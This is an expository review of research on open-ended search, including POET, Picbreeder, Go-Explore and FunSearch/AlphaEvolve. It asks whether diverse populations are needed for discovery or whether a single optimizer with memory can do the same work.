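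Wang and colleagues tested how much these detours mattered by giving other methods courses that POET had solved. First they trained new agents directly on each difficult course, with the same optimizer. On courses with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 respectively, while a solution required 230. The agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, because they lost 100 points for falling over. At each step the optimizer tried 512 slightly altered copies of the network, which is technically a population, but all the copies were close to one controller and faced the same problem.

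A second control trained agents on a curriculum of increasingly difficult courses. The first course was flat, and each time the agent scored 200, the next course either kept each obstacle as it was or moved it one step towards the target. This often worked for the easiest of three classes of target but consistently fell short on the harder two. In a third control, POET ran without transfer and solved no courses in the hardest class. With transfer, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts per run to replace a resident agent succeeded.

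The transfer control is the most convincing, because it changes only one part of the system. The curriculum control is less fair. Each attempt had as many training steps as POET used on the line of ancestors leading to the target, but this count leaves out the branches that led elsewhere. Someone who wanted only that target would have had to train those branches too, since nobody could have known in advance which branches would be useful. Someone might also have designed a better curriculum than the one the rule produced.

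The comparison also has a selection effect, because Wang and colleagues chose the target courses from those POET had solved. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target picked in advance. The results show that POET solved some courses that direct training didn't, but not how often direct training would solve courses that POET wouldn't.

A single program maintained all of POET's varied courses and agents. Each agent was a goal-directed optimizer, but the system was different because the goals multiplied and the agents could move between them. The obstacles had maximum sizes and the robot's body never changed, so the difficulty could eventually "max out".

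*Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original demonstration still did not balance creativity with optimization well. The new version could draw terrain more flexibly instead of combining obstacles from a short list. It also treated two courses as different if the existing agents ranked differently on them, so the programmer didn't have to specify which physical features matter. People still chose the simulator, the robot and the reward for walking forward.

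### Picbreeder with and without people

Picbreeder let people choose which pictures became parents, a choice usually made by an algorithm. A small network generated each picture by computing the color and brightness of every point from its coordinates and its distance from the center. The site showed 15 variants at a time. One person usually tires after 10 to 20 rounds, but another could continue from where that person stopped. A surviving data set contains 9,758 pictures published from 2008 to about 2016, along with their ancestry.

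Attempts to evolve finished pictures again by setting them as targets failed. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, report that twenty automated runs of 30,000 generations each did not reproduce a picture of a skull that visitors had bred in 74 generations.

This result depends on the optimizer. Earle and colleagues, reviewing later attempts, note that a quality-diversity search does better on these targets, and that gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, works well if the layout of the network is fixed beforehand. So a single optimizer with a single target can reproduce Picbreeder's pictures. But someone has to supply the target picture, whereas on the original site nobody had a skull in mind until one began to appear.

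Two networks that produce the same picture may also not be equally useful. Akarsh Kumar and others, including Stanley, Lehman and Clune, compared the network behind the skull that people had bred with one trained by gradient descent to copy the image. Changing a single connection in the bred network could open the mouth or wink an eye, while similar changes in the copy tended to wreck the image. If this holds more widely, the bred network would be a better stepping stone to other faces. But the comparison involves just a few images, and the two methods differ in more than whether they had a target.

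Another experiment by Woolley and Stanley suggests that judgment may matter more than the number of people. They let a user guide the search for a robot controller in the deceptive mazes and call on novelty search for new candidates when needed. This combination found solutions three to four times faster than novelty search alone. The gain came from adding a person's judgment of what looked promising, without a community or a shared archive.

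Earle and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such ingredients in a reconstruction that replaced the visitors with a vision-language model. Ten sessions ran at once and shared an archive. In each session, the model saw a mix of 100 popular, recent and random published pictures, and either chose one to develop or started afresh. It then selected parents for 20 generations and had to publish a picture at the end. They fixed the number of generations because the model kept publishing trivial variations when left to choose the length itself. Fresh copies of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5. Each run produced 2,000 pictures, and they ran every setting six times.

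The table compares some of the settings on depiction of common things, visual variety, and how widely short descriptions of the pictures varied.

| Who made the choices | Common things | Visual variety | Variety of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| One agent, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| One agent, remembers one step | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| One agent, remembers ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
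| One agent, a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

A little memory helped, because without any the model published the same picture repeatedly. More memory often reduced variety. With ten steps, several runs filled up with near-photographic views of soda cans from above. Remembering the whole session brought variety back to roughly the one-step level, but those runs were also instructed to publish something new, so memory may not have caused the improvement.

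The number of personalities had an uneven effect. With ten, each agent apparently stayed in its own part of the archive, because it could nearly always find one of its own pictures to continue. With 1,000, an agent usually had to start from a picture made by an agent with different tastes. Earle and colleagues suggest that this may have pushed the search into new areas, but they haven't tested the explanation. The personalities are a mild form of agent diversity, since one model played them all.

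By these numbers, the largest runs came close to the human site and beat it on descriptions. But the measures are weak. Random choices scored almost as well on both kinds of variety as an agent that remembered one step. Much of the high score for descriptions came from the uninterpretable grey patterns, which an AI captioner described in many different ways, so a system can score well on variety by making pictures that nobody would want.

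The remaining gap is easier to see in the pictures. In one line of descent, people evolved a face into an eye, then a frog, then a car. The model reached a similar car through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, so most of its steps were already related to cars. People tended to make larger leaps and publish sharper images. The model also had more of a goal than people did, since its instructions were to evolve pictures of familiar objects. That may have helped it produce recognizable images and made it less likely to pursue strange ones.

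### Competing automata

In Picbreeder, human taste guided the search, either directly or through a model trained on human material. In *Evolving Many Worlds*, Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tried to sustain variety in a system with no pictures to imitate and no tasks to solve. They used *neural cellular automata*, small neural networks that repeatedly update each cell of a grid based on its neighbors. They started from a version in which several networks compete for territory on the same grid, or "world". Each network trains continually to occupy more of the grid and can use its resources to attack or defend.

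Such worlds often become uninteresting. They may freeze or dissolve into noise, and sometimes one network takes over every cell, which Berdica and colleagues call a monoculture. Once a pattern becomes dominant, further training tends to strengthen it.

To remedy this, they trained 30 worlds side by side and selected those that differed from the others. After every 12 steps, the program added two scores for each world. The first was the world's distance from the 8 most similar entries in an archive of past behavior, which included each network's share of the territory and how quickly cells changed owners. The second used an image-recognition network to measure how much the world looked like the other 29. Every fifth round, mutated copies of worlds from the best quarter replaced the worst quarter. The copies kept their trained networks and the state of the grid, so they continued from a developed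 world instead of starting again.

Over 500 rounds, the worlds produced spirals, moving blobs with stable edges, and clusters that sent groups of cells across the grid to settle elsewhere. In worlds with seven networks, several networks coexisted in essentially every frame, and their evenness averaged about 82% of the maximum. In three independent runs, the combined score fell at first and then rose steadily.

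It is harder to say how much of this came from selecting worlds. Berdica and colleagues report the coexistence figures only for their own method. They show only example frames for the original system, which look like noise, and for a random search over settings, which have some regular cycles. The rising score is weak evidence of open-endedness because the program selected for it, and 500 rounds can't show whether the novelty would continue.

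The random search is still a useful comparison, because it also had 30 worlds and the same amount of training. If the example frames are representative, the variety came from selecting for difference and building on the results, and running many worlds in parallel wasn't enough. A single program protected that variety by ranking all 30 worlds and deciding which would continue. Competition inside a world wasn't reliable protection, since it let one network take over.

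## Can one optimizer with memory and randomness do what a population does?

One program ran all 30 competing worlds, just as one program ran POET's robots and the rebuilt Picbreeder. These cases suggest a general argument that discovery doesn't need a population. Any population algorithm is a set of instructions, so a single system with enough memory can carry them out.

### The simulation argument

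Carola Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, surveys a theory that makes this precise. It measures a search by how many candidates it has to test before it tests a best one. In the most general model, a program tests one candidate at a time. It remembers every earlier candidate and score, and it can use all of them, together with random numbers, to choose the next test. Such a program can imitate a population of 100 as follows:

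1. It stores 100 candidates and their scores.
2. It picks parents from the store and makes a child, following the population's own rules.
3. It tests the child and sets the score aside until it has tested the whole generation.
4. It applies the population's selection rule and begins the next generation.

The program tests the same candidates as the population would, with the same probabilities, so the best single search never needs more tests than the best population search. It may need fewer, because it gets each score immediately and can act on it before the rest of the generation is tested.

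*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives a similar proof for teams of AI agents that all use the same language model. One copy of the model holds a single conversation and takes on each agent's instructions in turn. It produces the same transcripts as the team, with the same probabilities, if all agents see the same history and only that history and the results from tools determine who acts next. The tools must also behave predictably, and the model must generate text by a fixed rule or from the same random numbers. In tests on coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, the single model performed about as well as such teams and cost less, because it didn't have to process the shared text again for every agent.

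Agents that work without seeing one another's drafts don't meet these conditions. One program could start a fresh conversation for each of them, but then "one agent" would only mean one controller. One model also can't simulate a team of different models unless it can reproduce what the others would write. In a pilot test, a single model matched one automatically designed mixture of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that is weak evidence about better mixtures.

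The simulation also needs enough memory. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic language model that reads only a limited length of text is no more powerful than a machine with a finite number of states. He connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory it could read and write, and without retraining, the model could simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any algorithm. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a model can do this without a separate memory if its own output can grow without limit. In principle, then, a language model could run any population algorithm one step at a time.

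So no population is necessary in principle, at least if each member follows rules that a computer can run. But a single machine would take longer, because it has to test candidates in sequence, while a hundred machines can test a hundred at once. Doerr describes a limit on how much this parallel testing helps when each new candidate is made by mutating one earlier candidate. On a problem with n bits and one best solution, a search that tests λ candidates per round needs at least on the order of λn/log λ + n log n tests, or n/log λ + (n log n)/λ rounds. More machines therefore shorten the search, but beyond a certain point each additional machine helps very little and the total number of tests rises.

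A simulation is also limited by the information available to the system running it. If a system that simulates 100 researchers has some piece of chemistry wrong, all 100 will probably share the mistake. Someone also has to specify what each simulated researcher is trying to do. A program could imitate a thousand independent laboratories if it could predict what each would find worth trying, but the only way to find that out may be to let the laboratories run.

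### Fifty starts and ten blocks

A small puzzle can show what a population contributes. A candidate consists of 50 bits, divided into ten blocks of five. A block scores 5 if all its bits are ones, and otherwise 4 minus the number of ones:

| Ones in the block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The best total is 50, but the score leads most blocks towards all zeros, which gives a total of 40 if every block ends up that way. Steepest hill climbing tries every single-bit change and makes the one that raises the total most. If a block starts with four ones, the climber changes the remaining zero to a one and gains 5 points. If it starts with three or fewer, adding a one loses a point and removing one gains a point, so the block ends up all zeros.

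Six of the 32 possible patterns have at least four ones, so the climber solves a block with probability 6/32. It solves all ten blocks with probability (6/32)¹⁰, or about 5.4 in 100 million, so it would need roughly 19 million restarts on average.

Suppose instead that a program saves the results of 50 random starts. The probability that none of them solved a given block is (26/32)⁵⁰, or about 0.00003. The probability that every block is solved in at least one result is about 0.9997. The program can then take one result and copy in the solved blocks it lacks from the others. A climb takes about 1,000 tests, so this method needs about 50,000 tests, while restarting until one climb solves every block needs about 18 billion.

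One climber can do the work of the 50 separate agents by making the 50 starts in sequence and recording the results. The method needs a store for those results and information about where the blocks begin and end, and the information is more valuable than the store. A program given the block boundaries can try all 32 patterns in each block while leaving the others unchanged, and solve the whole puzzle in about 320 tests. Without the boundaries, recombination often destroys what the climbs found. If one parent has five ones in a block, the other has five zeros, and the child takes each bit from either parent at random, the child gets all five ones only about once in 32 attempts.

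How much a small memory helps depends on the problem. Doerr describes an extreme case that Tobias Storch constructed, in which two particular candidates each reveal part of a clue to the best solution. A program that can remember only one tested candidate must test, on average, at least half of all possible candidates, which is about 560 trillion for 50-bit strings. A program that can remember two needs at most three tests. A much easier problem is to match a hidden string when each score gives the number of correct bits. There, a program that remembers one candidate can keep its number of tests within a constant factor of the best possible method's.

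### No search is best on every problem

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, rules out a general proof that populations search better. Under the theorem, all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible objectives, provided they never test the same candidate twice. For example, suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. Finding it takes two tries on average, whatever order someone opens the boxes in, because an empty box gives no information about which of the others holds the prize.

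Igel and Toussaint discuss a sharper version of the no-free-lunch theorem in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. For a finite set of equally likely objectives, every algorithm has the same average performance if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling which candidate gets which score in any objective from the set always produces an objective that is also in the set.

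Real problems rarely meet this condition. A small change to a good wing usually gives another fairly good wing, but shuffling the scores of all possible aircraft would put some excellent designs next to useless ones. Igel and Toussaint report that sets closed under permutation are a negligible share of all possible sets, and that practical classes of problems are unlikely to be among them. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) adds that the result also fails for algorithms that revisit candidates, as many practical searches do. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) shows that when candidates vary continuously, such results hold only in a few extreme cases.

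The theorem therefore means that no one can prove a population is better on every problem, but either a population or a single optimizer could still do better in practice, depending on the structure of the problem.

### When recombination helps

Theorists have studied this most closely on a family of problems called *Jump*. *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k* (Opris, Lengler and Sudholt, 2024) defines the score of an n-bit string as its number of ones plus k if it has at most n − k ones or is all ones, and as its number of zeros otherwise. With n = 100 and k = 4, a string with 96 ones scores 100, a string with 97 ones scores 3, and the best string scores 104. A search can easily reach 96 ones, but then it has to change the last four zeros without stopping at the low-scoring strings in between.

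The usual single-candidate search flips each bit with probability 1/100, so the chance that it flips exactly the four zeros is about 1 in 260 million. In general, when k of n bits must flip at once, the search needs on the order of nᵏ tests.

A population can contain two strings that each have 96 ones and four zeros, with the zeros in different places. These two parents differ in eight positions. A child that takes each bit from either parent at random gets ones in all eight with probability (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. If each parent has k zeros, the probability is 1 in 4ᵏ, regardless of the string's length.

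This works only if the population is diverse, since recombining two identical strings changes nothing. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener first proved the advantage in 2002, but only for algorithms that recombine extremely rarely, because they couldn't show that the population would otherwise stay varied. For realistic rates, the best later bound saved only about a factor of n. Opris and colleagues proved that the strings with n − k ones become almost as different as they can be. They obtained a running time on the order of μn log k + 4ᵏ/p, where μ is the population size and p is the probability of recombination. Their proof applies only if the population is larger than the number of bits and each pair of parents produces several competing children.

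Recombination doesn't create this variety on its own. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026) describes the usual explanation, that mutation spreads the population over many local optima and recombination then uses the differences. *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm* (2023) notes that recombination can also reduce diversity, which is why the early proof required recombination to be rare.

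The proofs show that a diverse population beats a simple single-candidate search, but other single searches can do much better than that simple one. Raising the mutation rate from 1/100 to 4/100 makes the jump in the example about 13 times more likely. Doerr's survey describes an algorithm that makes each new candidate by mutating one earlier candidate. It solves a closely related version of Jump using on the order of n log n tests, provided the gap isn't too large. When the score doesn't show how many ones a string has, the algorithm estimates the number by sampling nearby strings. It is designed for this problem, so it doesn't show that ordinary optimizers would do as well. But the simulation argument is about what a single system can do, and this algorithm solves the problem without recombination.

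A search can also represent variety without storing a population. The *compact genetic algorithm* keeps one probability for each bit, starting at one half. In each round it generates two strings from these probabilities, compares their scores and shifts the probabilities slightly towards the better string. Benjamin Doerr proved in *A Tight Runtime Analysis for the cGA on Jump Functions* (2019) that the algorithm can cross moderate gaps in essentially no extra time. The guarantee requires the number of bits in the gap to be less than one twentieth of the natural logarithm of the string's length, so even a two-bit gap would need a string of more than 10¹⁷ bits. The result shows that a list of probabilities can replace a stored population in theory, but it doesn't apply to problems of ordinary size.

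### Archives, crowds and unnecessary members

Quality-diversity algorithms also have proven advantages. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that had room for the same number of candidates, the same random start and the same mutations. The only difference was that a new candidate competed with the occupant of its own cell in MAP-Elites and with the worst member of the whole population in the other algorithm.

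One of their problems is to choose at most k items when additional items bring diminishing returns, as when placing sensors whose ranges overlap. MAP-Elites sorts candidate sets by how many items they contain. It finds a set worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value in polynomial time, meaning that the number of tests grows only as a power of the problem size. On some instances, the ordinary algorithm needs exponential time to get much above half of the best possible value. Qian and colleagues proved a similar gap for set cover, the problem of choosing sets that together contain every element in a list and have the smallest total weight.

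Both algorithms had populations of the same size, so having many candidates wasn't enough. The advantage came from protecting small sets that would later grow into good large ones. But an optimizer designed for this problem doesn't need an archive. The standard greedy algorithm keeps one set, repeatedly adds the item that improves it most, and has the same 63% guarantee. MAP-Elites in effect reproduces this method through mutation.

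*Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) shows how much an archive's performance depends on the choice of cells. An archive that keeps one string for each possible number of ones solves Jump in O(n² log n) tests, however wide the gap. The same bound holds for every problem whose score depends only on the number of ones, including some that are highly deceptive. The archive fills an empty cell even with a poor candidate, so it can move straight across the gap. But the proof no longer works if zero and one swap meanings for some of the bits, although the problem is otherwise the same.

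On easy problems, additional candidates can waste tests. *Average Drift Analysis and Population Scalability* (2013) considers objectives with a single peak, where some small change always improves any candidate that isn't already optimal. A standard evolutionary algorithm that always keeps its best candidates takes longer on average with any population of two or more than with a single member. The most useful test is always a change to the current best candidate, and a larger population uses some of its tests on the others.

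An optimizer with a single candidate can also do well on deceptive problems if it uses some randomness. The *Metropolis algorithm* keeps one candidate and occasionally accepts a worse one. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) found, by proof and by experiment, that Metropolis was much faster on a benchmark of deceptive blocks than every previously analyzed algorithm, including population-based ones. Each trap in the 50-bit puzzle above is deeper, so accepting worse candidates might help much less there.

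### Does searching for novelty ever stop?

These results are about reaching a known best solution, whereas open-ended discovery has to continue. Novelty search always rewards whatever differs most from its archive, and *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (Wiegand, 2020) tested whether this is enough to keep the search spreading out. Candidates were points in an unbounded five-dimensional space. Mutation added a small random number to each coordinate, and a new point entered the archive if its novelty score, based on the three nearest entries, was at least 0.45.

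Wiegand tracked how well the archive covered the space and how tightly its points were packed. In all seven versions with a separate population, coverage stopped improving within 500 generations, but new points kept entering the archive. The search was mostly filling gaps between old points instead of moving outwards. A version that drew its parents directly from the archive took longer to reach this state.

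The comparison by generation is somewhat misleading, because the population versions made between 8 and 32 children per generation and the archive version made only one. The space also had no task and the mutations never became larger, so the results might differ on richer problems. But the experiment shows that neither a population nor a reward for novelty guarantees endless discovery. Wiegand suggests choosing more parents from the archive's leading edge. A search that returns to promising places in its archive could do this without a separate population.

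### Go-Explore

Go-Explore is the most direct test of whether a single agent with a good memory can explore where ordinary optimizers fail. Its developers, who include Lehman, Stanley and Clune, tested it on old Atari video games. In one of them, *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb ladders, avoid enemies and collect keys before earning most of the points, so random play almost never produces a score to learn from.

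Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that earlier agents failed for two reasons. They forgot how to get back to promising places, which the researchers call *detachment*. They also took so many random actions on the way back that they seldom arrived, which the researchers call *derailment*. Go-Explore, which *Go-Explore* (2019) first described, repeats a short loop:

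1. It chooses a saved game state from an archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. It returns to that state without exploring on the way, usually by restoring the simulator.
3. It explores from there with random actions. In the Atari runs, it took 100 actions and repeated the previous action 95% of the time.
4. It shrinks each new screen to a coarse grey image and groups similar images into a cell.
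5. It saves any state that reaches a new cell, along with the actions that led there. If it already knows the cell, it keeps whichever route scores higher or is shorter.

The archive resembles the one in MAP-Elites, but it stores places the player can reach rather than different kinds of player. Once the search has found good routes, a second phase trains a neural network to follow and improve them under random disturbances, such as a button that sometimes stays pressed. Without this phase, the method would only produce a fixed sequence of actions.

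The table gives some of the 2020 results, after the second phase and without special knowledge of the games.

| Game | Best earlier algorithm | Average human | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 69,571 | 95,756 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 12,326 | 19,671 |

When Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by room, position, level and keys, Go-Explore's average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. At about the same time, DeepMind's Agent57 beat average human scores across the Atari games with a quite different method, although under easier test conditions. Go-Explore's archive may therefore not be the only solution to the problem.

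An experiment with a simulated robot arm gives better evidence about why Go-Explore worked. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and it earned a reward only for using the correct shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore with an agent that used the same cells and received a bonus for reaching rarely visited ones. That agent visited only a fraction of the cells and never found the reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase used. Go-Explore reliably found routes to all four shelves, and the trained robot succeeded in 99% of trials. Seeking novelty wasn't enough in this task, and the researchers attribute the difference mainly to derailment.

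Go-Explore doesn't need agents with different goals or ways of thinking. The Atari runs explored from 100 saved states at a time, but only to finish sooner. The archive held a wide variety of states, so the result is evidence that diverse candidates help and that diverse agents aren't necessary. This fits the simulation argument, since one optimizer got past sparse and deceptive rewards by saving stepping stones and returning to them.

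Being able to restore a simulator is a large advantage that a chemist or a company usually doesn't have. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that trained a network to return to saved states by playing the game. With cells based on knowledge of the games, it averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 on *Pitfall*, so restoring the simulator wasn't essential. But each game still had fixed rules and a scoring system chosen by people. Go-Explore shows that one agent can explore a difficult environment thoroughly, but not that it can keep finding new ones.

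Later systems use a language model for some of these steps. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) compares several systems in this family. In one, a language model picks a saved state that looks promising and explores from it. The paper's own system, GLoW, makes several attempts from the chosen state and uses what it learned from earlier attempts to guide the next. Both keep the archive, but the language model makes choices that were previously random.

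### One loss function, many authors

Language models seem to be a counterexample to the claim that following one objective leads to a dead end. In pre-training, an optimizer adjusts a single network to reduce one *loss function*, which measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text. The network learns to translate, program and do arithmetic without anyone having to set these as separate targets.

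This is a problem for the broadest version of the case against objectives. But unlike the distance to a maze exit, the loss averages over an enormous number of different predictions, so learning a little French or arithmetic can reduce it even if the model is still poor at everything else. This resembles the method of Boldi and colleagues, which divided one objective into many smaller ones. Predicting text may be less deceptive than most ambitious goals because so many intermediate skills reduce the loss.

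The training data also come from a population of people with different knowledge and aims, who had already done much of the exploring. A model that learns calculus from textbooks doesn't have to find the stepping stones that led to it.

Imitation can still produce something better than its sources. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only to predict moves in records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They explain this by *low-temperature sampling*, which makes the model choose its most probable moves more often. If many players make different mistakes but usually recognize a good move, the good move will be the most probable one. The model then acts somewhat like a majority vote and can avoid individual players' mistakes.

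*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes three ways an imitator can surpass its sources, and each requires some variety in the data. Averaging out mistakes works if different people's errors are unrelated. Combining specialists' knowledge works if they mostly write about what they know. Combining skills in new ways requires varied wording and examples of how pieces of knowledge fit together. The paper says its framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

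So the language model is a good counterexample to the claim that broad abilities require a population of learners, but a weaker one to the claim that discovery needs independent people somewhere in its history. Even that history doesn't always need human variety. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, became stronger than its predecessors without learning from any human games. It produced its own data by playing against itself, and the rules of Go determined who had won. Most open-ended research has no comparable rule for deciding which new questions were worth asking.

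## Do language-model discovery systems need their populations?

Some parts of mathematics and programming do have a rule for recognizing progress, because a short program can score an answer. In code evolution, a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The best-known systems keep a large population of programs and have made new mathematical discoveries. Their success may not be due to the population, because they also rely on a model trained on a great deal of human writing and on experts who set up the problem. To find out what the population adds, researchers have to remove it and keep everything else the same.

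### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

Google DeepMind (2023) presented FunSearch as the first system to make discoveries on open mathematical problems with a large language model. One of these problems concerns *cap sets*, collections of points on a many-dimensional grid in which no three points lie on a line. FunSearch didn't list points directly. It searched for a short function that gives every point a priority. A fixed program then went through the points in that order and added each one that didn't break the rule. The search works as follows:

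1. A person writes the fixed program, called the *skeleton*, along with a simple first version of the priority function and an evaluator that scores the result.
2. FunSearch stores working functions in a database divided into islands, subpopulations that evolve apart from one another.
3. It takes two functions from one island, puts them in a prompt and asks the language model for a better one.
4. The evaluator runs the new function. If it works, it joins the island with its score.
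5. From time to time, FunSearch deletes the islands with the lowest scores and restarts them from high-scoring functions on other islands.

The language model replaces the random mutation used in older systems, and it works far better. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) describes a test on a related problem, where the best possible answer was a set of 3,003 vectors. After more than 50 million programs, the best set found through random changes was still at least 240 vectors short.

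AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, rewrites whole files of code instead of one short function. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system needs thousands of model calls, while FunSearch used millions. Each prompt contains a program to improve, other programs for inspiration, their scores and any background the user supplies. The model replies with edits, and the evaluator tests the edited program. The program database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind.

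AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for an answer instead of the answer itself. Each program might start from the best construction found so far and have 1,000 seconds to improve it. Over a run, programs that are good at fine adjustments can replace those that made large early gains. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49.

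As in POET, one controller runs everything, so these systems can provide evidence about candidate diversity but not about independent actors.

### Removing one part at a time

The FunSearch team ran ablations, which remove one part of a system to see how much it matters. The task was to find the full set of 3,003 vectors, which mathematicians use to prove results about cap sets. The team ran each version five times, with about 2.5 million programs per run.

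| Version | What it lacked | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | nothing | 2 of 5 |
| One program per prompt | a second program to combine with the first | 1 of 5 |
| One island | separate subpopulations | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | earlier discoveries in the prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | the fixed program written by people | 0 of 5 |

Removing evolution or the skeleton lowered FunSearch's average score the most. With one island, FunSearch still found large sets, but none of its five runs found the full-size one, compared with two of five for the full system. This is weak evidence for islands, because if one island worked as well as several, two successes among the ten runs would both fall in the full-system group about 22% of the time. The single island also still grouped its programs into clusters, so it kept some variety.

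How people set up the problem mattered at least as much. On a smaller version, the researchers noticed that the complete solutions FunSearch found were all symmetric, although fewer than 1% of all complete solutions are. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets. FunSearch found the full set of 3,003 vectors only with this restriction.

AlphaEvolve's developers ran ablations on matrix multiplication and on the *kissing number* problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. They tested five reduced versions:

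- **No evolution:** the model received the same starting program every time.
- **No context:** the prompt left out background about the problem.
- **No evolving instructions:** the model could not revise the instructions in its own prompts.
- **No full-file evolution:** only a limited part of the code could change.
- **Small model only:** the stronger language model was absent.

All five ablated versions did worse than the full system, but none of them removed the islands or the grid while leaving evolution in place. The first version shows that building on earlier programs helps, but a search that kept improving a single program would also build on earlier ones. The ablations therefore support keeping a memory of past work, but they don't show that the memory has to be diverse.

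### A much simpler search

The strongest challenge comes from Gideoni and colleagues, who compared elaborate systems with two simple ones. *Independent sampling* sends the same prompt to a language model repeatedly, runs all the programs and keeps the best. *Sequential sampling* starts with 20 programs. It picks three at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of score, adds them and their scores to the prompt, and asks for 20 more. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch.

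They tested these methods in three domains, with a different limit in each.

| Domain | Main rival | Limit | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | matched or beat rival on 4 | matched or beat rival on 6 |
| Designing agents for a mathematics contest | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | roughly 50 to 90 tested designs | about level with ShinkaEvolve | not tested |
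| Ten machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours | matched or beat rival on 3 | matched or beat rival on 6 |

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, used five islands in this comparison. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine mathematical problems, probably with a smaller budget. But for the kissing number in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402.

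The agent-design task shows how testing many candidates can mislead a search. Each method designed a series of up to ten language-model calls to answer contest questions. It tested its designs on 30 questions, three times each, and chose the one with the highest score. The chosen designs scored more than ten percentage points lower on the next year's contest, while a majority vote over several answers dropped by about five. High scores in the first test were often due to luck, and testing more designs makes a lucky high score more likely. Retesting promising designs on more questions led to a better choice, but that design only matched a majority vote over ten answers.

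For the mathematical problems, the choice of search method mattered less than the *formulation*, the way an expert turns a question into something a program can score. In one problem, the goal is to find the smallest constant in an inequality about functions and their Fourier transforms. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best value from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting a few coefficients. Gideoni and colleagues changed the formulation by allowing more coefficients and rescaling the functions to avoid numerical errors. With the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482 for $20, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

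Knowledge in the prompt also changed the results. In the circle-packing problem, independent sampling reached a total of only 2.632 within the $20 limit. It reached ShinkaEvolve's score of 2.63598 with 1,000 programs when the prompt included a function that finds the largest possible radii for fixed centers. Extra knowledge could also make results worse. ShinkaEvolve found that packing in all three runs when it started from a crude layout of tiny circles, but in only one of three from a more sophisticated layout of rings.

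Users of AlphaEvolve seem to have had similar experiences. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) covers 67 problems, and Gideoni and colleagues cite its observation that a good formulation, or a mention of the right theorem, can determine whether a search gets stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. None of the systems in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison changed the formulation, and a system that never does so can't be very open-ended, however many programs it keeps.

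Some of the case for populations survives this comparison, because both simple methods still generate many candidates. Sequential sampling also builds on some of them, and it did better than independent sampling on four mathematical problems and worse on two. Neither method uses islands, keeps a long-term archive or favors high-scoring parents. The study is therefore good evidence that elaborate population management often isn't worthwhile, but weaker evidence about whether variety itself helps.

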